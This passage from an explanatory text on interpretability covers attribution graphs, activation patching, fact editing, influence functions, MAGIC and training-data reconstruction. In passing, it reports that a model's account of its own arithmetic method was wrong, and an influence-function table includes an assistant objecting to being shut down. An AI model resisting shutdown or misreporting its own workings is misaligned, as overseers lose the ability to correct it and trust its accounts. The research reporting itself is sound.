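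Features for particular pairs of digits work like entries in an addition table, and Ameisen and colleagues show why the model needs them or something similar. Suppose a feature adds a contribution from each of two numbers and should exceed its threshold exactly when the numbers sum to 5. The contributions for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 add up to the same total as those for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the first two sums both exceed the threshold, at least one of the others must too, although neither equals 5. A feature for a sum therefore can't come directly from the features for the two numbers, and the digit-pair features provide the intermediate step.

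Interventions largely support the two-path explanation. When the researchers inhibited the features for the final 6, the last-digit path weakened, the estimate stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98. The 8 looks like the last digit of 9 + 9, but the researchers warn against reading too much into it, because inhibiting the final 9 gave 91, while the same logic would predict 92.

The table entry for 6 and 9 was also active outside arithmetic, in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the next item was the year, 1995. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 36 plus 1959, again a number ending in 9. Replacing this entry with the one for 9 and 9 changed the predicted year to 1998.

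Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. The model learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, but it learned to add by whatever methods gave correct answers, and nothing in training required its explanations to match those methods. The example covers one sum and one short explanation, so it shows that a model's account of its method can be wrong, but not how often.

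### Where the graphs fail

The researchers estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even in those cases the graphs cover only a small part of what the model computes.

Error nodes are one reason the trace is incomplete. In a representative graph for the 18-layer model, 61% of the influence on the output traced back to tokens in the prompt. The rest began at error nodes, which have no inputs and no label. The problem is worse with unusual text. When a request to write malware was disguised with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

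The graph also treats attention patterns as fixed, so it doesn't show why the model took information from one position and not another. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally", and the graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally". In simpler models, attention goes to that position because the word before it matches the current one, but the graph leaves this out. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options but didn't show how the model had picked out 1945.

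A graph can also omit a feature whose inactivity matters, because it shows only active features. Lindsey and colleagues found features that promote declining to answer. These features are active by default, and the names of well-known people suppress them. Explaining a made-up answer would require finding out why these features were inactive, but the graph would leave them out.

Feature labels can also be too broad or wrong. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active for all twelve, so a label like "say 'during'" covers a set of narrower features. They could check arithmetic features on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, but even there they had mislabelled several at first. From example texts alone, they took the table entry for 6 and 9 to be a feature for sums ending in 5.

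Ameisen and colleagues also tested how well the graphs predict the effects of interventions in general. They removed features one at a time, compared the effect on later features with the influence calculated from the graph, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. When they made the same change in the corrected substitute and in the original model, the effects one layer later were similar in direction (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. A long chain of features in a graph is therefore less reliable than a short one, unless an intervention confirms both ends.

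### Activation patching

Interventions don't require a substitute model. Activation patching, an older technique, copies an activation from one run of a network into another and measures how the output changes. In the small network, the input (2, 1) gives both hidden units an activation of 1, and the output is 4. The input (1, 2) gives h1 an activation of 0 and h2 an activation of 1, and the output is 1. If we run the network on (1, 2) but set h1 to 1, its activation in the first run, the output rises from 1 to 4. Copying h2 instead changes nothing, because its activation is the same in both runs.

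The unit h1 accounts for the whole difference between the two outputs, but not for the whole output of 4, since removing h2 would lower it to 3. Patching explains the difference between two outputs, so its result depends on the choice of the second input, much as the result of integrated gradients depends on the choice of baseline.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used patching to find where a language model recalls a fact. They studied GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 48 layers. For a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model completes with "Seattle", the procedure has three runs:

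1. The first run is normal, and a program records the vector at every layer and position.
2. The second run adds random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", and the probability of "Seattle" drops.
3. The third run adds the same noise but restores one recorded vector, to see how much of the probability comes back.

Meng and colleagues repeated the third run for every layer and position. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the vector at the last token of the subject ("Needle" in the example) in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. They concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network retrieve the fact when the model processes the end of the subject's name.

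They followed this up with ROME, an editing method that changes the weights of one MLP layer so that the model gives a new answer, for example that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The edits worked, including on differently worded prompts. This seemed to confirm that they had found where the model stores such facts.

### Finding a fact and editing it

If so, an edit should work best at the layer where patching has the largest effect. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this prediction in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They traced individual facts in GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, as Meng and colleagues had done, and edited the facts at different layers. Layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in how well ROME's edits worked. Adding the patching result for that fact and layer raised this only to 94.8%.

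Since patching and editing might measure different things, they also tried versions of the editing task that were closer to patching. In one, the edit had to make the model give the original answer despite noise in the subject. Patching results helped more here, but added at most about three percentage points.

The small network shows how this can happen. Suppose we want the output for (2, 1) to be 10 instead of 4. We can raise either the outgoing weight of h1 from 3 to 9 or that of h2 from 1 to 7. Either edit works, even though h1 supplied most of the original output. But the edits have different effects on other inputs. At (1, 2), where only h2 is active, the first edit leaves the output at 1 and the second raises it to 7.

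A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the edited weights had stored the fact, since new weights can override an answer that comes from elsewhere. The patching result still shows that information about the subject was passing through that position at that layer, because restoring the vector brought back the answer. But the vector in layer 15 contains everything earlier layers added to it, so the information may have come from any of them.

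### Several circuits for one behaviour

More than one circuit may also look correct. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Maniu and colleagues examined networks small enough for a program to check every possible circuit. One task was "exclusive or", where the answer is yes if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They called a circuit valid if it gave the right answer for every input with the rest of the network removed. They then counted the ways to read each valid circuit's units as logical operations such as "and" and "or".

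In a single trained network, they found 85 circuits with perfect accuracy and an average of 535.8 valid interpretations per circuit, or more than 45,000 explanations in total. They also tried the reverse, starting from a candidate algorithm and looking for activations that respond to interventions as the algorithm's variables would. Different algorithms passed this test on the same network, and one algorithm could match different parts of that network.

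A network with four hidden units can illustrate both kinds of ambiguity:

y = max(0, x1 − x2) + max(0, x2 − x1) + max(0, x1 + x2) − 2·max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

We read an output above 0.5 as yes.

| x1, x2 | First two units only | Last two units only | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each pair of units gives the right answer on its own. The first pair detects whether one input is on without the other. The second detects whether at least one input is on and subtracts the case in which both are. A researcher who found only one pair would have a circuit that passes the test but would misunderstand how the whole network works.

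A single unit can be ambiguous as well. The third one, max(0, x1 + x2), has an activation of 0, 1 or 2. It computes "or" if we treat anything above 0 as "true", but "and" if we treat only 2 as "true".

Large language models are too big to search this way, so nobody knows how many circuits would fit the Dallas prompt. Its graph does contain parallel routes, the path through Texas and the shortcut. Méloux and colleagues suggest that a unique explanation may be unnecessary if the one we have predicts the model's behaviour and lets us control it. The Texas circuit meets that standard fairly well, because it predicted the effect of the California features. That would not be enough for someone who must rule out other mechanisms, such as an auditor looking for hidden behaviour.

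### The Dallas prompt in open models

Only Anthropic can run these experiments on Claude, but outside researchers have repeated the Dallas example on models whose weights are public. The free program *circuit-tracer* calculates and displays attribution graphs, and lets users change a feature and observe the output. The website Neuronpedia also offers the graphs. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) used it to trace the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, with a public transcoder of about 2.5 million features. Like the original, this setup holds attention fixed, so it can't explain why the model attends to particular tokens.

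Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, traced questions of this type in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, using the model's own MLP units instead of a transcoder. They write that earlier studies of Llama and two closed models found very similar circuits, which first recall the state and then its capital. The agreement across models, and between features and ordinary units, makes it less likely that the Texas step is a product of Anthropic's transcoder.

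Their main aim was to automate the work that people had done by hand. For every unit in a graph, their program calculates how much each token of the prompt contributed to the unit's activation, and how much the unit contributed to the score of each likely answer. It groups units for which both sets of numbers are similar, and a language model writes a description of each group. A second language model then has to predict the numbers from the description. The score is the correlation between its predictions and the real values:

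| Descriptions of the groups | Score for inputs | Score for effects on answers |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.779 | 0.648 |
| Written by a language model | 0.774 | 0.812 |

These are averages over eight groups from the questions about capitals, including "Dallas", "Texas" and "say Austin". The automatic descriptions were about as good as the human ones for inputs and better for effects. For the inputs of the "say Austin" group, however, the human descriptions scored 0.665 and the automatic ones 0.437. A description that another language model can use may differ from one that helps a person. The researchers still choose the number of groups, and a different number would divide the same circuit differently.

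### Reading intermediate words directly

A more recent method from Anthropic looks for steps like Texas without building a graph. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens in July 2026 and applied it mainly to Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the vector at a given layer, it estimates which words the vector would tend to make the model say, now or later in the text. The central quantity is

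J = average of ∂(vector at the last layer) / ∂(vector at this layer)

J is a table of gradients, averaged over 1,000 texts and over all later positions in each. Multiplying a vector by J estimates the vector's effect on the last layer, and the model's ordinary output step converts that estimate into a score for every token. For example, if raising one entry of the vector by 1 raises the score of "nine" by 3 in one text and by 1 in another, the lens uses the average, 2. Averaging keeps the vector's general effect and removes effects specific to one text.

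In one test, Sonnet 4.5 had to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying out an unrelated sentence about a painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" in some layers and "seven" in later ones. Neither number appeared in the prompt or the copied sentence. In the last few layers, it showed only the rest of the word.

The lens shows what a vector tends to make the model say in general, which is closer to what feature visualization shows than to the cause of a particular output. Finding out whether a word matters in a given case still requires an intervention. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the vector's components along the directions for two words and left everything else unchanged. They asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. When they swapped "soccer" with "rugby", it answered "Rugby".

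They compared three versions of this exchange in 14 categories, such as sports, countries and animals, and counted how often the new word reached the model's five most likely answers:

| What the researchers exchanged | New word among the top five answers |
|---|---|
| Directions from the lens | 88% |
| The part of the model's representation of the word that lens directions can describe | 59% |
| The rest of that representation | 5% |

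The part in the second row typically makes up 6% to 7% of the representation's variance. The rest had a 5% success rate, which fell to zero when the researchers also stopped it from re-creating the lens directions in later layers. A small part of the representation therefore determines which word the model reports. This is somewhat expected, because the lens selects directions for their effect on words.

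The results are more informative when the exchanged word isn't the answer. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues describe one such case in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The model read a Spanish passage, and the researchers exchanged "Spanish" for "French". Asked for the country's currency before the euro, the model answered "Franc" instead of "Peseta". As in the swap of Texas for California, changing one intermediate word changed a different word that depends on it. But when the model continued the passage, it still wrote in Spanish, so whatever kept it in Spanish did not depend on the direction that the researchers had changed.

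The paper's title refers to a neuroscience theory that information becomes conscious when many brain processes can use it. Gurnee and colleagues compare how the model and the brain function but take no position on whether the model has experiences. They also note that the lens covers only words that are single tokens, and that its results are mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the layers.

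The commentary includes an independent replication by Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability research at Google DeepMind. He reproduced the core claims on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He accepts that the model stores some intermediate results in this form but is not convinced of all the finer details, some of which may not carry over to other models. He also notes that the lens takes little compute and seems to work well with as few as ten texts of 128 tokens. By comparison, Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder for a model with nine billion weights takes more than 3,800 hours on a high-end graphics processor. Nanda expects the lens to produce many false positives and miss some of what matters, and he would use it mainly to find hypotheses worth testing.

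## Tracing an output to training examples

An attribution graph can trace the answer "Austin" back to features for Texas, but it takes the model's weights as given. Training produced those weights, so one can also ask which training examples were responsible for the answer. Researchers usually make this question precise by asking how the output would have differed if one example had been left out of the training data.

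### Retraining without one example

Retraining a network without a particular example would directly measure that example's effect, but doing this for every example takes far too long. Times reported in *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) imply that ResNet-9, a small image classifier, trains in three to five minutes on one high-end graphics processor. Its training set has 50,000 photographs, so retraining without each one in turn would take between three and six months. Training a large language model even once costs millions of dollars, according to *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023), and its training data contain many millions of texts.

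Retraining can also give an ambiguous answer because a network starts from random weights and sees the examples in a random order, so two runs on identical data produce somewhat different networks. If an output is 10.0 after one run and 10.4 after another, and leaving out the example lowers it by 0.1 on average, a single retraining without the example could easily show a rise. Averaging over many runs shows how the example affects a typical network, while retraining with the same starting weights and order shows how it affected one particular network.

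### The influence function

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, used a technique from statistics to avoid retraining the model. They calculated how its output would change if a training example counted very slightly more or less, then extrapolated to estimate the effect of removing the example.

Training looks for the weights θ that minimize the average loss over n examples. The loss L(z, θ) measures how wrong the network is on the example z. Each example pulls the weights toward values that would reduce its own loss, and at the minimum the pulls cancel out. If one example counts a little more, by an amount ε, its extra pull shifts the weights until the average loss resists equally strongly. The size of the shift depends on H, the curvature of the average loss, which describes how quickly this resistance grows in each direction:

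change in weights ≈ −ε · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ)

Here ∇L is the gradient of the example's loss, and H⁻¹, the inverse of H, converts that gradient into a change in the weights. If the average loss curves eight times as sharply for one weight as for another, the same gradient moves the first weight only an eighth as far.

Each example has a share of 1/n in the average, so leaving one out means setting ε to −1/n. Multiplying the change in the weights by ∇f, the gradient of the output f, gives the effect on the output:

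change in f without z ≈ (1/n) · ∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ)

The formula is easy to check on a model with a single weight θ, which is also its output. The training examples are the numbers 1, 2 and 9, and the loss for each number z is ½(θ − z)². The average loss is lowest at the mean, so training gives θ = 4. The gradients for the three examples are then 3, 2 and −5, which sum to zero. Both H and ∇f are 1, so the estimated effect of leaving out the 9 is ⅓ × (−5) = −1.67. Retraining without the 9 gives θ = 1.5, the mean of 1 and 2, so the actual change is −2.5.

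The estimate falls short because it assumes that every reduction in the importance of the 9 has the same effect as the first small one:

| How much the 9 counts | Exact mean | Mean according to the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Fully | 4 | 4 |
| Half | 3 | 3.17 |
| Not at all | 1.5 | 2.33 |

With more examples, each one matters less and the straight-line estimate improves. For the mean of 1,000 numbers, the estimate would be too small by only 0.1%.

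Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, point out that the error can become large again when one leaves out a whole group of examples. Leaving out both the 2 and the 9 changes the mean from 4 to 1, a change of −3, but the separate estimates of 0.67 and −1.67 add up to only −1. They added a second-order term to the formula, which made its estimates correlate better with the real effects in linear models.

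For a network with a million weights, H would have a trillion entries, so Koh and Liang approximate the product of ∇f and H⁻¹ without writing H out. They do this once for each output they want to explain, using repeated calculations that each take about as long as computing a gradient. They then multiply the result by the gradient of each training example.

### Comparisons with real retraining

Koh and Liang checked their estimates by removing training examples and retraining. For a linear classifier of handwritten digits, with 7,840 weights and 55,000 training images, the predicted and actual changes matched closely. They also tested a convolutional network with 2,616 weights, stopping its training before it had fully converged. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86 over the 100 most influential images. However, after removing an image, they continued training this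 network from its trained weights for another 30,000 steps instead of starting afresh, which probably kept it closer to the original.

In another experiment, Koh and Liang planted a fault in the data and then tried to find it. They trained a classifier on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital, after removing all but four of the children. Three of those four had returned, and the classifier made wrong predictions for many other children. The cause wasn't obvious from its weights, since 14 of the 127 patient features had larger weights than the one for being a child. But when they traced one wrong prediction, each of the four children was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. No evidence of this kind ever supported the guess that DeepDream's dumbbells had arms because of the training photographs.

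An influential example need not resemble the input. Koh and Liang built a classifier of dogs and fish from an Inception network by training only its last layer. Some of the training images that most helped it recognize a particular fish were photographs of dogs. They also used influence to choose changes to the training images that were too slight for a person to notice. For 335 of 591 test images, changing just one of the 1,800 training images in this way and retraining reversed the prediction. This is good causal evidence, but only for a last layer trained on its own, where the mathematics is much simpler than in a full network.

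*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) reports worse results for full networks. The estimates were fairly accurate in small, shallow networks, but often wrong in deep and wide ones such as ResNet-50, and highly imprecise at the scale of ImageNet. Their quality also depended on the training settings and the choice of test image. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues considered the reason for these failures unclear and examined how researchers validate the estimates. Random differences between training runs can hide the small effect of one example, so an accurate estimate can still fail validation.

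### What the estimate measures in a deep network

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) divided the error into five sources, three of which accounted for most of it. Grosse and colleagues explain that those three arise because deep networks violate two assumptions: that there is a single best set of weights, and that training has reached it.

To see why the first assumption matters, suppose the model of the numbers 1, 2 and 9 has two weights and outputs their sum. The weights (1, 3) and (4, 0) fit the data equally well, as does any other pair that adds up to 4. Training could end at either pair, depending on where it started. H then has no inverse, because raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount doesn't change the output. The second assumption usually fails, because people stop training early to save money or to prevent the network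 from fitting its examples too closely.

The 2022 paper therefore proposed a different question, which influence functions answer better. It starts from the trained weights θₛ and asks where they would move if the example z counted slightly more or less, while the outputs on the training data and the weights themselves stayed close to their present values. The new weights minimize

(average change in outputs) + ε · L(z, θ) + (λ/2) · ‖θ − θₛ‖²

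where λ sets the penalty for moving away from θₛ. In the model with two weights, a very small λ is enough to settle the ambiguity. The estimated effect of leaving out the 9 is to lower each weight by 0.83, so their sum falls by 1.67, as before.

Influence functions describe a small adjustment to a finished network and do not predict the result of a new training run. Grosse and colleagues therefore expect them to miss any large reorganization during training, such as the formation of a new circuit.

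### Language models with up to 52 billion weights

Before 2023, no one had applied influence functions to a network with more than about 300 million weights. That year Grosse and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, applied the method to four of the company's language models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion weights. They estimated how training examples affected the probability of a whole answer to a prompt.

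The researchers approximated the curvature with EK-FAC, short for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature. It treats the layers as independent, so each layer has its own, smaller table. Within a layer, it assumes that the incoming activations are unrelated to the gradients coming back, so the layer's table splits into two much smaller ones, one for its inputs and one for its outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, so its full table would have 16 trillion entries. The two small tables have 17 million in total. A last step measures the curvature again along the directions that these tables define, which adds 4 million numbers and corrects some of the error. The researchers included only the MLP weights and treated the attention weights as fixed.

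They compared the results with direct solutions to the adjustment problem from the 2022 paper, on several small networks and the 810-million-weight model, because comparing them with retraining would have taken too much computation. EK-FAC was about as accurate as the older, iterative method and far faster when there were several outputs to trace. This shows that the approximation is good, but not that the adjustment problem captures what happened in training.

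Computing a gradient for every text in the training data would have cost as much as training the model, so they tried two ways of reducing the work:

- One was to rank the texts by the words they share with the prompt and answer, giving rare words more importance, and examine only the top 10,000. This is fast, but it excludes texts that influence the answer without sharing its words.
- The other was to scan at least 10 million unfiltered passages of 512 tokens, computing each passage's gradient once and comparing it with many prompts at the same time. To fit those prompts into memory, the researchers compressed their gradients, with almost no effect on the scores.

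Even the larger scan covered only part of the training data, so they probably missed some passages more influential than those they found.

### Influential passages in small and large models

The passages that influenced the smallest model often had only words in common with the answer, while those for the largest model were more often related in meaning:

| Answer | Influential passage, 810 million weights | Influential passage, 52 billion weights |
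|---|---|---|
| An AI assistant objects to being shut down | An article on Israeli politics containing "continue existing" | A science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer seems lonely |
| The solution to a sum about selling clips | A legal dispute over the clips on an elevator | A worked calculation about numbers of friends |
| A warning against trading safety for helpfulness | A comment containing "a race to the bottom" | An article on designing goals for AI systems |
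| A search program with meaningless variable names | Text that repeats the letters A, B and C | The same kind of program in another language |

For simple facts, such as which index measures inflation, even the smallest model's influential passages often contained the necessary information.

Grosse and colleagues also took the ten English passages that most influenced each model's answer to two prompts, then translated the prompts and answers into Korean and Turkish. The English passages had almost no influence on the translated answers in the smallest model, but their influence grew with model size.

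The table gives a somewhat favourable picture. Grosse and colleagues skipped passages whose influence was concentrated on a few tokens, because these often seemed irrelevant. They don't know whether such passages reflect errors in the method. In a few cases, they also chose an example from slightly lower in the ranking. But crowdworkers they asked to read the most influential passages for seven prompts found most of them relevant.

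No single passage accounts for any of these answers. For the warning against trading away safety, the most influential passage in the largest model had a score of 0.126, meaning that training on another copy would make the answer about 13% more probable. Scores above 0.1 were rare. In the model with 22 billion weights, the top 1% of passages supplied 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the prompt. The researchers conclude that the model learned to give such answers from many texts together. But when the answer completed a famous quotation, such as a line from Tolstoy or the Gettysburg Address, the top 100 passages all contained nearly the same words.

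The answers about shutdown and safety came from an assistant that Anthropic built by further training a large model. The analysis used smaller models without that further training, so it shows which texts made such an answer more likely in those models, but not why the assistant gave that answer rather than another.

### Stating a fact and influencing an answer

Grosse and colleagues found that the influence of a sentence stating the answer depends on its word order. They tested how much various invented sentences would raise the probability of completing "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was" with "Zorald Pfaff". Rewordings had a strong influence as long as the name came last. When it came first, as in "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia", the influence was much weaker. Deleting the words about the presidency from the reversed sentence did not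 reduce its influence further, so the remaining influence came from the name alone.

Reversing the order also reduced influence in translation. For an English text followed by its Mandarin translation, one training passage in the same order had an influence of 0.116. Putting the Mandarin first reduced this to 0.030, and the Mandarin text alone had an influence of 0.020. The researchers suggest that a model handles words it has read mainly in its lower layers and words it is about to predict in its upper layers, so learning to predict "Zorald Pfaff" involves different weights from learning to read it. They caution that these are local estimates, and that a full training run might still teach a model to connect the two orders.

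*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) found that, for real facts, an ordinary word search was better at finding passages that state a fact, while a gradient-based method was better at finding passages that influence the model's answer. The two sets can differ. For example, a model that names Paris as someone's birthplace may have been trained on a biography that says so, but many other biographies that mention Paris may also have made the city a likely answer to any such question.

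Benchmarks for tracing facts often depend on knowing which text states each fact. *TRAK* (2023) describes a benchmark that trains an existing language model further on a set of abstracts and keeps only the facts the model gets right afterwards but not before. *DataDignity* (2026) trains models on articles about invented things, so the answers can't come from earlier training data. It also includes deliberately misleading articles that a tracing method must not select. Both designs establish where the model could have learned a fact. But a method can find the right article by matching its content, so a good score doesn't prove that the method measures influence.

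### Searching for matching text

OLMoTrace, a tool developed mostly at the Allen Institute for AI (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), finds passages in trillions of tokens of training data that match a model's output word for word. It does not try to measure how much those passages influenced the output. Its index lists every position in the training data in alphabetical order of the text that starts there, so looking up a phrase is like looking up a word in a dictionary. Finding a phrase among a trillion positions takes about 40 comparisons. The tool finds the longest matching stretches and ranks the documents that contain them by similarity to the output.

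A match shows that the words were available for the model to learn. Liu and colleagues rightly don't claim that the document caused the output. The model might have produced a common phrase without that document, and thousands of other documents may contain the same words. A search for exact matches can also miss real influences, such as the scene with the lonely computer, or data that looks unrelated but can pass a trait from one model to another.

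Small changes in wording can make a source harder to trace. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code whose variables had been renamed. The tool did well on snippets of seven tokens, which rarely contain a changed name. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored about 30 to 45 percentage points below a competing method on a measure of how high the true source ranked. Each new name interrupts the match, and the short pieces left occur in many other programs.

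*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace to see where a model with 32 billion weights repeats its training data when it makes moral judgments. Exact matches were uncommon overall. Of the matching tokens, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in the decision. A decision is usually much shorter than the reasoning before it, so it would contain few of the matching tokens even if the model copied both equally often. The small share therefore doesn't show that the decisions depend less on the training data.

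### Following the training run backward

Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, avoids the assumption that training has reached a minimum. Training is itself a long calculation, in which each step computes new weights from the old ones and a few examples. One can therefore compute a gradient through the whole of it, much as backpropagation computes a gradient through a network's layers:

1. The program trains the network and saves enough information to reconstruct the weights at every step.
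2. It computes the gradient of the chosen output with respect to the final weights.
3. It goes back through the steps, from last to first. At each one, it calculates how the output depends on the importance of every example used there, and on the weights before that step.
4. It adds up the results for each example.

Suppose the weight in the model of the mean starts at 0 and training takes one step, halfway to the mean of 4, ending at 2. If the 9 contributes nothing to that step and everything else stays the same, the weight ends at 0.5, a change of −1.5. Following the step backward gives exactly −1.5. The earlier formula, applied at θ = 2, gives ⅓ × (2 − 9) = −2.33, because it doesn't account for training stopping after one step.

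Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing random subsets of the training data, retraining on the rest and measuring the loss on test examples. They calculated the rank correlation between the actual and predicted losses. With 1% of the data removed, the correlation was 0.96 for ResNet-9, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a Google language model they had trained further to follow instructions, it was 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing. The predictions became less accurate as they removed more data, up to 20%, as expected from a straight-line estimate.

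EK-FAC was one of the earlier methods in this comparison, so the result weakens confidence in what Grosse and colleagues found with it, but doesn't directly refute their findings. Predicting the effect of a random 1% of the data requires getting many small influences right, whereas Grosse and colleagues mainly looked at the few passages with the largest scores. Ilyas and Engstrom also fixed the starting weights and the order of the examples to explain one particular network, while the earlier methods predict how networks trained on the data would behave on average.

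MAGIC's accuracy also depends on training being smooth, meaning that a small change in the importance of an example has a steady, predictable effect. Many standard training procedures are not smooth, and finding a smooth version can take work. A simple remedy is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but this leaves out the influence of the examples in those steps.

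MAGIC needs a separate backward pass for each output, which takes three to five times as much computation as training the network. For one output of ResNet-9, this took 15 minutes, while EK-FAC and TRAK took 20 to 100 times as long. Their running time hardly rises with the number of outputs, so they become faster than MAGIC somewhere between 20 and 100 outputs. For a language model that cost millions of dollars to train, tracing a single answer through the full training run would cost several times that amount.

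### Fine-tuned and commercial models

Most people use language models that have been fine-tuned, or trained further after learning from a large text collection. Grosse and colleagues expected this stage to be harder to analyse with influence functions. Many sets of weights fit the fine-tuning data, and which set the model ends up with depends heavily on the path training takes from its starting point. MAGIC follows that path, which may help explain its success with Gemma-2B. But the experiment traced outputs only to fine-tuning examples, so it could not show how anything the model had learned earlier contributed.

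*Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) proposes a way to extend influence functions across both stages. Its accuracy test for EK-FAC covered a single stage of training, in a model with about 1.6 million weights. Leaving out the attention layers, as Grosse and colleagues had done, reduced the accuracy score from 0.612 to 0.523. The paper describes this loss as acceptable for large models because leaving out those layers saves so much computation. The loss is still noticeable, and results from a model this small are weak evidence about one with billions of weights.

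Researchers also disagree about what would count as success. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that these methods should be judged by whether they help people make better decisions about training data. It adds that the examples that have influenced a model most so far are not necessarily the best ones to train it on next. For instance, a model that has already learned a fact from a text may gain little from training on it again. By that standard, even perfectly identifying the examples behind one answer would not be enough, because someone would still have to find out why those examples mattered.

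All of these methods require the training data. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) calls attribution for language models "still largely unsolved" and notes that commercial services don't disclose what they trained on. Outsiders can use OLMoTrace on models with public training data, but not on those services' models.

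## What a trained network keeps of its training data

A trained network can reveal something about the photographs or texts that shaped it, even to someone without access to them. Class images give only a vague idea of this data. Google's generated images of dumbbells included arms, which hinted at what the training photographs contained, but they did not reproduce any of those photographs. Researchers have since recovered much more, including near-copies of individual training images. They have also found cases in which neither the weights nor the content of the data shows where a behaviour came from.

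### Images that match stored statistics

*Dreaming to Distill* (Yin, Molchanov and colleagues, 2019) made better class images by using statistics that most image classifiers already store. Many networks have batch normalization layers, which rescale each channel's activations during training and keep a running record of the channel's mean and variance (the average squared distance from the mean). This record is a rough summary of how the training photographs activated the network.

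Their method, DeepInversion, starts with a batch of images made of random noise and changes the pixels to minimize

(error in the intended class labels) + (penalty for roughness and extreme pixel values) + α · R

R = Σ ‖μ − μ*‖ + Σ ‖v − v*‖

Here μ and v are the means and variances of a layer's channels over the batch of generated images, μ* and v* are the stored values, and the sums run over the layers. The constant α sets the weight given to mismatches. R penalizes images that reach the right label through activations that photographs would not produce. Yin and colleagues call the method without R "DeepDream", although it is the class-image procedure, not the amplification in Google's released code.

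The resulting pictures look much more like photographs, with clouds around a balloon and water around a catamaran. Other classifiers also recognize them. The table shows how often four other networks assigned the intended class to images made with ResNet-50:

| Classifier | With stored statistics (DeepInversion) | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 80.1% | 6.7% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 90.9% | 13.9% |
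| Inception-v3 | 92.7% | 27.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 28.0% |

Yin and colleagues also trained a new network from scratch on 140,000 generated images, teaching it to match the original network's outputs. The new network classified 73.8% of real ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 77.3% for the original. They could therefore recover much of what the original had learned from 1.3 million photographs without using any of those photographs.

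The images still aren't copies. Yin and colleagues compared generated pictures of handheld computers with the most similar training photographs and found that they differed. They checked only one class, but the objective doesn't require copies for any class, because different activations can have the same mean and variance. If three photographs give a channel activations of 1, 5 and 6, the mean is 4 and the variance is 4.67. Activations of 2, 3 and 7 have the same mean and variance, so the search doesn't favor the first set. It also compares the statistics of a whole batch with the stored values, so no single image has to match them.

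Another of their experiments, on CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, shows that the statistics depend little on particular images. A new network trained only on generated images reached 84.4% accuracy when the search used the stored statistics, and 83.6% when the search used statistics calculated from 100 randomly chosen photographs. Since 100 photographs gave nearly the same result as the whole collection, the statistics can't contain much about any one of the others.

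In a second version of the method, the search favours images that the original network classifies correctly and the new network does not. This made hands appear in the pictures of handheld computers, much as arms had appeared in Google's pictures of dumbbells.

### Training images recovered from small classifiers

In *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022) recovered individual training images from the weights of trained networks. They trained small networks on 50 to 1,000 images to tell either animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 or odd from even handwritten digits. Some recovered images were slightly noisy but otherwise very similar to the originals.

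The method relies on a theorem about what happens when training continues after a network has classified every training example correctly. Under certain conditions, and apart from their overall scale, the weights approach a state in which

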